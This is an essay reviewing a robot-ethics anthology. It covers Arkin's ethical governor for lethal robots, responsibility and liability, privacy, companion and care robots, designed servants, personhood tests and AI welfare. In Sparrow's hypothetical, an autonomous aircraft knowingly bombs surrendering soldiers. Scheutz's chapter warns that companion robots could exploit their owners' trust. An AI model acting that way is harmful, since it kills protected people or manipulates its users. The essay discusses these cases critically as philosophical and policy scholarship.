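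His evidence about people comes from a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's mental health team. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. More than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. About a tenth admitted to mistreating noncombatants, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Such mistreatment was nearly twice as common among those with high levels of anger.

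Arkin argues that a robot would avoid some of the causes of this behaviour. It would not feel anger or panic, and because it has no need to protect itself, it could wait until it was surer of a target. It also need not dismiss evidence that contradicts what it expects, as people under stress tend to do. Arkin also suggests that soldiers might behave better if a robot in their unit could report what they did.

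The central component of his design is the *ethical governor*, which sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It uses prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, roughly as follows:

1. The robot proposes an attack. By default, it doesn't have permission to fire.
2. The governor checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if it would break any of them.
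3. The governor looks for an obligation, such as an order for this mission, that requires the attack. If there isn't one, it blocks the attack.
4. The governor estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep this harm acceptable, given the target's importance. If it can't find any, the robot doesn't fire.

In one of Arkin's test cases, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters are legitimate targets, but the rules prohibit attacking a cemetery, so the governor blocks the attack at step 2. Step 3 makes the design stricter than one that permits everything it doesn't forbid.

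The rest of the design supports the governor. Arkin wants the robot's ordinary behaviour to produce lawful proposals in the first place. If the robot still does something wrong, simulated guilt increases and restricts which weapons it can use. Before operators send the robot out, another component shows them what they will be responsible for.

### The school bus

*The Economist* illustrated Arkin's work with a drone sent to destroy a car full of terrorists. The drone holds its fire while the car overtakes a bus full of schoolchildren, and attacks only once the bus is out of danger. Under the governor, the car satisfies step 3 throughout, but the drone can't get past step 4 while the bus is too close.

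Sharkey asks how the drone would know that the bus was full of schoolchildren and not guards, though he admits that Arkin doesn't list this among the robot's tasks. If the drone took the children for guards, the governor could treat their deaths as a military gain, and the rules meant to protect the bus would help to justify destroying it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also asks how anyone can ensure that the governor classifies people correctly when soldiers may not wear uniforms.

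Sharkey also objects that laws need interpretation, so a robot that followed them blindly would still not be ethical in the way a person is. Although it can't feel a desire for revenge, it can't feel sympathy either. He would rather spend the money on training and monitoring soldiers. He worries that military publicists could use the promise of a robot with a conscience to quiet opposition while civilians went on dying. He sees value in constraints that reduce civilian casualties, but thinks people should call them safety constraints.

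Arkin's main reply was to limit what the robots would do. He imagined them working alongside soldiers on specific missions, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, in conventional wars with few civilians nearby. He didn't propose them for fighting insurgents. He agreed that robots weren't yet good enough at telling civilians from combatants, and supported a moratorium on their use until they could do as well as soldiers. But he opposed a permanent ban, because it would rule out robots that might eventually save civilians whom soldiers would have killed.

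Arkin is right that robots should be compared with real soldiers, and the survey gives some reason to think a robot could behave better. But it isn't evidence that one would, since anger is only one cause of civilian deaths and misidentification is another. His narrower missions also weaken the case for the governor. A robot hardly needs an ethical component if it only fights where there are no civilians, and one that moves freely will meet situations that nobody planned for. Sparrow reviewed two rounds of the debate between Arkin and his critics in *Robots and Respect* (2016), then turned to the moral foundations of the rules on conduct in war to look for what makes robotic killing wrong.

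### No unit for proportionality

Step 4 of the governor requires some measure of acceptable harm, and Sharkey argues that none exists. Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The law has no unit for measuring either, and no formula for weighing an insurgent's death against a child's. Any calculation would also have to allow for the chance that the target isn't there. Sharkey cites a case in which CIA drone operators thought they had found Osama bin Laden and killed three people, who were reportedly local men collecting scrap metal.

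Better sensors can't supply a metric for proportionality, so this argument has aged much better than the one about cameras and hoods. But commanders have no such metric either. Sharkey says they make these decisions almost daily, by a subjective measure. The lack of a metric therefore doesn't show that people judge proportionality well and robots badly. Sharkey can point to the difference that a court can ask commanders to justify their decisions and punish them for bad ones, so his argument about proportionality relies heavily on the one about accountability.

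### Who answers for a robot's war crime?

Sharkey compares punishing a robot to telling a washing machine that you will break its door off if it doesn't remove stains. He takes the underlying argument from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft doesn't make a mistake. It recognises the surrender, and perhaps calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers who could be responsible for this crime:

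- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also do things they could neither predict nor control.
- **The commander.** The commander sent the aircraft, but didn't choose the target, and the orders didn't determine what the aircraft would do.
- **The machine.** Punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine that could really suffer would matter morally as much as a soldier does, which would defeat the purpose of sending it instead of one.

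Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own choices but aren't mature enough to be fully responsible for them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already named this kind of problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

The argument applies only to machines with quite a specific amount of autonomy. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. The responsibility gap opens only when a machine acts on something like its own reasons, which takes more than operating unsupervised for a few hours. If a robot is merely unpredictable, someone is usually to blame, because an officer who sends it into a crowded town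 is reckless. If the officer had excellent reasons to trust it, the deaths look more like an accident. Sparrow allows for accidents unless the weapon typically leaves nobody to blame.

In the book's ninth chapter, *Responsibility for military robots*, Lokhorst and van den Hoven (2012) consider when responsibility could shift from a robot's designers to the robot itself. Sparrow's answer depends on whether the robot can suffer, which is one of the more questionable parts of his argument. If punishment is meant to prevent another atrocity, engineers can retrain the robot, and it doesn't matter whether this hurts. Retraining wouldn't satisfy people who think a war criminal deserves to suffer, and it would leave the victims' relatives with nobody to confront.

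Hellström likewise suggests that punishment might make sense for a robot that learned from praise and blame. He also considers letting society share the responsibility, as it does with road deaths. People accept some of these deaths in return for the benefits of traffic, and rarely blame whoever set the speed limit. The comparison is uncomfortable because drivers and pedestrians benefit from roads, while the people a military robot kills by mistake probably do not benefit from the robot.

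Champagne and Tonkens (2013) offer a more practical reply in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as a "blank check". This largely answers the complaint that blaming the commander would be unfair, since a volunteer knows the terms. The proposal works only if the volunteer faces real penalties, and it may encourage armies to look for someone willing to take the blame when they should be testing the robot.

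### Extending the treaties

In chapter 10, Richard O'Meara considers how existing law, such as the Geneva Conventions, could serve as a starting point for governing military robots. States have already agreed to these rules, but officials can apply old rules to new weapons rather mechanically. Sharkey describes how the US military had approved the Hellfire missile and, separately, the Predator drone for surveillance, and its lawyers then decided that a Predator armed with Hellfires didn't need another review.

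Sharkey complained that there weren't even international discussions about autonomous robots in war. He, Asaro, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann had founded a committee in 2009 to press for arms control. An international campaign for a ban began in April 2013, and that November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states agreed to hold an expert meeting on the subject. The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. States later asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group was still debating how to define an autonomous weapon in 2025, and no treaty specifically on such weapons is in force.

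### One accident, three robots

Asaro's chapter 11 covers both civil and criminal law, and robots with different degrees of autonomy. The differences are easiest to see in a single accident, such as a hospital's laundry robot knocking down a visitor and breaking her hip.

If a porter steering the robot by remote control looked away, the porter was negligent. The hospital would probably have to pay under *vicarious liability*, which makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. If the brakes failed, the visitor could sue the manufacturer under *product liability*, the law on defective goods.

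A semi-autonomous robot steers itself while a porter watches and can stop it. If the robot causes harm, a court would have to ask whether the porter had time to react and whether the manufacturer had explained when the robot needed help. More than one party may be partly at fault.

Liability is harder to assign when the robot is fully autonomous. Suppose nobody was watching, and the robot had learned over several months to take a shortcut through the waiting room. If the manufacturer should have foreseen this, product liability still works, and Asaro says in Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots* that it mostly applies to robots as it always has. If nobody could have foreseen it, there may be "a victim with no perpetrator", as Calo puts it in Stanford CIS's *Four Questions Ryan Calo*. One remedy is to extend vicarious liability, so that the hospital pays for harm by its robot much as it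 would for harm by an employee. The visitor would then receive compensation without anyone having to decide whether the robot was a moral agent.

Punishment is harder to extend to robots. Asaro's title, "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn", adapts an old complaint that corporations have neither. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. A court can fine a corporation, but a robot has no money to lose, and destroying it wouldn't deter other robots.

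Legislators have concentrated on compensation. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must implement by December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it is sold, so the manufacturer could well be liable for the laundry robot's shortcut. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. There is still no general approach across jurisdictions, as *Liability for robots I* (2021) found.

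None of this closes the responsibility gap Sparrow describes. Insurance can pay for a broken hip, but compensation doesn't make anyone responsible for the decision to kill, which is what Sparrow wants.

### Three threats to privacy

In chapter 12, Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, identifies three ways robots threaten privacy. The most obvious is surveillance, because robots can carry cameras and other sensors to places where people couldn't easily go. US constitutional law may offer less protection as such devices spread. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to scan a home with a thermal imager, partly because the public didn't generally use such imagers.

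Robots can also give outsiders access to the home. A hacked laptop may expose files and a view from the desk, but a hacked household robot may let the hacker move around and pick things up. Researchers at the University of Washington found in 2009 that outsiders could gain control of household robots already on sale, including their cameras. Police might also seek the recordings a robot makes during its normal work.

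The third threat comes from robots as social actors. People tend to respond to humanlike machines as though someone were there, so a robot in the living room could deprive its owner of solitude even if it recorded nothing. People may also confide in it, and the way they treat it could reveal things about them that they would never type into a search engine. Calo thinks the law is least equipped to handle this threat, since the harm may not involve anyone collecting information without permission.

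## Attachment, care, servitude and robot rights

Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, thinks the response to humanlike machines that worries Calo can also make people love a machine that can't love them back. He calls this a unidirectional emotional bond, and it is the subject of chapter 13. Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, argues roughly as follows:

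1. A social robot moves around by itself and appears to decide what to do.
2. People therefore see it as an agent, at least to a limited degree.
3. They become attached to it.
4. The robot can't return the attachment, because it has no feelings.
5. Whoever controls the robot can use the attachment to exploit its owner.

People work out what others intend from their faces, gestures and posture. *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, by Scheutz and the psychologist Charles Crowell, describes much of this processing as fast and automatic. An owner may therefore know that a robot has no intentions and still react as if it did. The impression seems to be stronger when the robot makes its own decisions. In an experiment described in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz 2009), people saw such a robot more as a member of their team and found it easier to interact with.

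People seem to become attached to robots easily. In ISPR's *Companion robots are here. Just don’t fall in love with them* (2017), Scheutz says people become attached even to the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner with no face. He worries that these bonds could deepen when robots touch the people they care for.

People who trick a friend into a bad purchase normally feel some guilt, but a robot wouldn't, so a hacker could use one to recommend products to an owner who trusts it. Scheutz also considers companies that design their robots to do this. Companies seem more likely than hackers to do it, since they don't have to break into the robots.

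### Does a robot affect people as a person would?

Scheutz's chapter discusses experiments in which a robot's presence affected people much as another person's would. Schermerhorn, Scheutz and Crowell (2008) describe one such experiment, with 47 students, in *Robot Social Presence and Gender*. People tend to do better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones when someone is watching, and the researchers wanted to know whether a robot would have the same effect.

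About half the students did multiplication problems with a robot standing near the desk, and the rest did them with the robot hidden behind a screen. On hard problems, such as multiplying a three-digit number by a two-digit one, men got 63 percent right when the robot was in view and 91 percent when it was hidden. Women got about 67 percent right either way. On easy problems, the robot made no significant difference for men or women.

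The drop among men is large, but it was the only significant difference in four comparisons, and the sample was small. Other robotics researchers later failed to reproduce the audience effect. Doing worse at arithmetic near a robot is also very different from being attached to it. Schermerhorn and colleagues also found that students disclosed less about themselves when the robot asked the questions than when they first filled in the survey alone on paper. This fits the idea that they treated the robot like a person, but it fits less well with Calo's suggestion that people may confide in robots.

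Chatbots have since allowed a more direct test of Scheutz's warning. In a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more emotionally and to socialise less. But the researchers didn't control how much anyone used it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though this advantage shrank among heavy users.

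The trial suggests that Scheutz was right about dependence, but that dependence can develop without a robot that moves. It also gives little support to the idea that a more lifelike machine is always more dangerous. There is less evidence about companion robots. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger and colleagues, 2026) examines documents from the team that developed ElliQ, a companion robot for older people living alone. It notes concerns that vulnerable users may engage with such products too much, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

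As a remedy, Scheutz proposes giving robots emotional mechanisms that could become the basis for real feelings. A robot that could feel guilty might refuse to cheat its owner, but it might also suffer, which is the problem Hughes raised. A company that wanted to exploit its customers could also leave out the guilt. Rules about what a companion robot may sell to its owner would be easier to write and enforce.

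### Levy and Whitby on robot lovers

In chapter 14, on robot prostitutes, David Levy makes a prediction and a moral argument, which the legal scholar John Danaher separates in an article for IEET. Levy predicts that people will have sex with robots for the same reasons they pay prostitutes. Clients want variety, freedom from complications, sex that they can't get otherwise, and some sense that the prostitute likes them. A robot might maintain this last illusion better than a person could, because its designers could program it to dote on its owner.

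Levy argues that most people accept vibrators, and that using a sex robot is similar enough to make moral objections to it "anomalous". He also suggests that a user's partner may see it as no worse than masturbation. The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews object that he ignores the bonds with robots that Scheutz describes in the previous chapter. A sex robot's appearance and behavior could affect both the user's feelings and the partner's.

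This objection succeeds, and Levy's own prediction supports it. If clients want a robot that seems to like them, they want something no vibrator offers. Danaher adds that the comparison fails for a robot that shows signs of being a person, though it works for a lifeless doll. Sex with such a robot would be permissible only under conditions like those that apply between people, presumably including consent. Danaher finds nothing inherently wrong with sex with simpler robots, and thinks the consequences are hard to predict. Some partners might feel threatened, for example, while others might be relieved.

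Blay Whitby, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, answers Levy in chapter 15. He holds that "peaceful, even loving, interaction among humans is a moral good in itself", and that people should distrust the motives of anyone who introduces technology that tends to replace it. He worries that isolation could drive people to robots for love. The abstract of his TU Wien talk *Do You Want a Robot Lover?*, which shares the chapter's title, argues that having a robot lover is other people's business too, because widespread use would change society.

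Levy could reply that a robot doesn't replace anything for a person who has no one. That is a good answer for one lonely person but a weaker one as a policy, since a cheap robot could become an excuse for relatives and governments to do less about loneliness. Still, Whitby's principle doesn't justify a ban, because television, which we don't ban, also takes up evenings that people could spend together, and nobody has a duty to provide someone else with a lover.

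The dispute continued in 2015, when the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson argued for a campaign against sex robots. She objected that Levy modelled relations with robots on those between prostitutes and their clients.

### Safety and liberty in robot care

Whitby's argument also covers caregivers, where it matters more because a small child or a frail old person may have little say in who provides the care. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012), chapter 17, describes South Korean and Japanese manufacturers racing to build affordable robot "nannies". The robots offer games, quizzes and limited conversation, and let an adult watch and listen from elsewhere.

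A robot that keeps a child safe has to recognise danger. A girl climbing onto a chair may be about to fall, or she may just be playing pirates. If the robot can't tell, it will either let some children get hurt or keep interrupting harmless games. Parents face the same choice, but they usually know what their child can manage. Manufacturers will probably prefer too much restriction, since parents can sue if a child is injured but can hardly sue because a robot stopped a game. An earlier paper, Sharkey and Sharkey's *The crying shame of robot nannies*, also discusses the use of restraint and the deception of children who may think that the robot cares about them.

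The conflict is different with older people, because adults are entitled to take some risks. A robot that stops a man from using his own stove may prevent a fire, but it also takes a decision away from him. Cameras that make him safer also reduce his privacy.

Robots may also replace human visitors. Studies of Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch and sound, had reported benefits for older people. The Sharkeys warn that such results depend on "the alternatives on offer". A robot seal may be much better than an empty room but no better than a visitor, or even a toy.

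In 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues reported a trial that tested the comparison with a toy. The 415 participants, all people with dementia in Australian care homes, received Paro, a version of Paro with its robotic features switched off, or only their usual care. Paro did better than usual care on mood and agitation, but its only advantage over the switched-off version was that people engaged with it more. This is the kind of result one would expect from the Sharkeys' warning.

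Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson are more hopeful. *Robot Caregivers* (chapter 16) distinguishes care by robots from care by people with robots' help, and judges both by whether they help people flourish. In a companion paper, they use the *capabilities approach*, which assesses a person's life by what that person is able to do and be. A robot that helps a disabled woman leave the house expands her freedom, while one that only makes it easier for others to leave her alone does not. The approach gives designers a useful question, but it doesn't settle how to weigh safety against liberty. Borenstein and Pearson also worry that human caregivers will stop being meaningfully involved as robots spread.

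### The Person-o-Matic

In chapter 18, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) considers robots that, unlike those with no inner life, could mind doing the laundry. He argues that a robot could be a person with full moral standing, and that people could design such a robot to serve them and might do so without wronging it.

Petersen isn't defending slavery, which he thinks is always wrong. In an earlier paper, *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he says that slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will. He also rules out changing the desires of someone who already exists. His servants would want to serve from the start, much as a retriever wants to fetch.

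Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. It can use either biological material or metal and plastic. He asks which buttons it would be permissible to push, and considers four cases:

- A typical person. The machine combines a couple's DNA and produces a child that they could have had in the usual way. If this is permissible, so is making a robot with a similar mind, since what someone is made of doesn't affect their moral standing.
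- An enhanced person. This person dislikes tobacco or takes unusual pleasure in mathematics. Parents already try to bring up children with such tastes.
- General servitude. This person enjoys nothing more than making other people happy. Natural selection might one day produce people like this, and it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one.
- Specific servitude. This person loves washing clothes, driving passengers safely or looking after one family's children.

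At each stage, Petersen challenges the reader to name a change that could make the act wrong. In another article for IEET, Danaher reduces the argument to a few steps. It isn't wrong for people to have their deepest desires satisfied. Someone could create an artificial person whose deepest desire was to serve, and give it the opportunity to do so. Other things being equal, then, creating such a person isn't wrong.

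Even if it is fine to satisfy a desire that someone already has, this short version of the argument doesn't show that it is fine to create someone with that desire. The four cases have to show this, so the argument depends on whether the last case resembles the others.

The strongest objection is that the maker chooses the servant's purpose in life for the maker's own benefit. Petersen answers that everyone starts with desires they didn't choose. Kant forbade using people *merely* as a means, and a robot that loves laundry pursues its own end while it cleans someone's shirts. Just as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating, the robot could reason itself out of washing clothes, and Petersen agrees that it would then be wrong to make it continue. He also thinks that if people stopped wearing clothes, they would be obliged to dirty some for the robot to wash.

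A later critic replies that such servants would be worse off than slaves. Slaves can at least object to their slavery, whereas the design of a willing servant succeeds only if the servant never objects. The servant's right to reconsider, in Petersen's account, doesn't help much, since he says the servant might be about as unlikely to use it as people are to give up food and sex.

The critic is right that the cases differ. A company that sold laundry robots would profit from the appetites it gave them, whereas nobody gave human beings their appetites for profit. The company would also have every reason to make second thoughts as rare as possible. Petersen's safeguard therefore relies on manufacturers to make their own product less dependable.

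In the 2007 paper, Petersen thought the main problem was that servants might lead unfulfilling lives, without much friendship, art or philosophy. His answer uses the *nonidentity problem*, a puzzle about choices that determine who will exist. If the maker had pushed the button for a sculptor, the launderer wouldn't have had a better life, because he would never have existed. Petersen admits that this reasoning has odd results, since it would also excuse the miller's daughter for promising her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise, she would never have married the king and had that child.

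He therefore allows that it may be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor, because the world would contain less well-being. But he sees nothing wrong with making both. If it were wrong to create a worthwhile life whenever a better one was possible, it would be wrong for most people to have children.

This is a good reply, but it applies equally to human beings engineered for menial work. In 2007 Petersen argued that the few theories that can explain why it is wrong to engineer humans this way don't apply to robots. In the chapter, the Person-o-Matic also makes biological launderers, and he finds no principled objection to them either. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the argument.

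Petersen himself sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here", and doesn't know whether this is irrational or the beginning of a better objection. He gives the feeling little weight because people's gut reactions to those who seem different have a bad record. In a later chapter, Petersen (2016) extends the argument to sex robots, and suggests that designing them to serve people sexually may be very good for the robots.

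### The Turing Triage Test

Petersen can stipulate that his servants are people, but someone would have to find out whether a real robot is a person. The usual requirements for personhood, which Abney discusses in chapter 3, are hard to check from outside. Sparrow's test in chapter 19 is meant to show when a machine has become a person.

The Turing Triage Test is set in a hospital during a power failure. A doctor has only enough electricity to keep one of two patients alive and must choose between them. Later the power runs lower, and the doctor must choose between the surviving patient and the hospital's AI, which can reason and hold a conversation and would be permanently destroyed by losing power. The AI passes the test if the second choice is the same kind of moral dilemma as the first. It would then sometimes be reasonable to save the machine and let the patient die.

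Sparrow thinks that future machines would probably count as people if being a person were just a matter of having certain mental capacities. He finds this conclusion so implausible that he rejects the theory behind it. He thinks the idea of a person depends instead on responses such as grief, sympathy and remorse. A doctor might be haunted for years by a patient's death, for example, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could feel this way about a machine unless it had a body and a face about as expressive as a human's.

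Expressiveness is easy to fake. Dale, Puzio and colleagues treat anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to other things, as a key idea for understanding humanoid robots. A company could exploit this tendency by giving a sad face to a companion robot that feels nothing, while a machine that suffered but looked nothing like a person would get no sympathy.

Sparrow could answer that he is asking which responses make sense, and that people's actual feelings can be mistaken. But he would then need some other way to tell when remorse over a machine makes sense, which is much of what he wanted to use the test to decide. A machine that failed the test might also still matter somewhat. Most people would save a human patient before a dog without much hesitation, but they still think it is wrong to torture dogs.

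In chapter 20, the engineer Kevin Warwick complicates the contrast between people and machines. His group at the University of Reading grew rat neurons on a bed of electrodes and connected them to a small wheeled robot. Signals from the robot's sensors stimulated the neurons, whose activity steered the robot. Warwick asks whether a robot with a brain made of human neurons could deserve to count as a person. People who think only living brains can be conscious couldn't rule out consciousness in such a robot just because it was a robot.

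In 2012 the book's reviewers thought no reasonable person would argue that any existing robot deserved rights. By 2026 the debate had largely shifted from robots to language models, and from rights to welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* argued in 2024 that companies should prepare for a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally. In 2025 Anthropic began a research program on the welfare of its models and let some of them end persistently abusive conversations. It said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral standing.

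A 2024 Utah law bars the state's government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that companies shouldn't build systems that seem conscious. He expects people to believe in the illusion so strongly that they campaign for the systems' rights, a worry close to Scheutz's.
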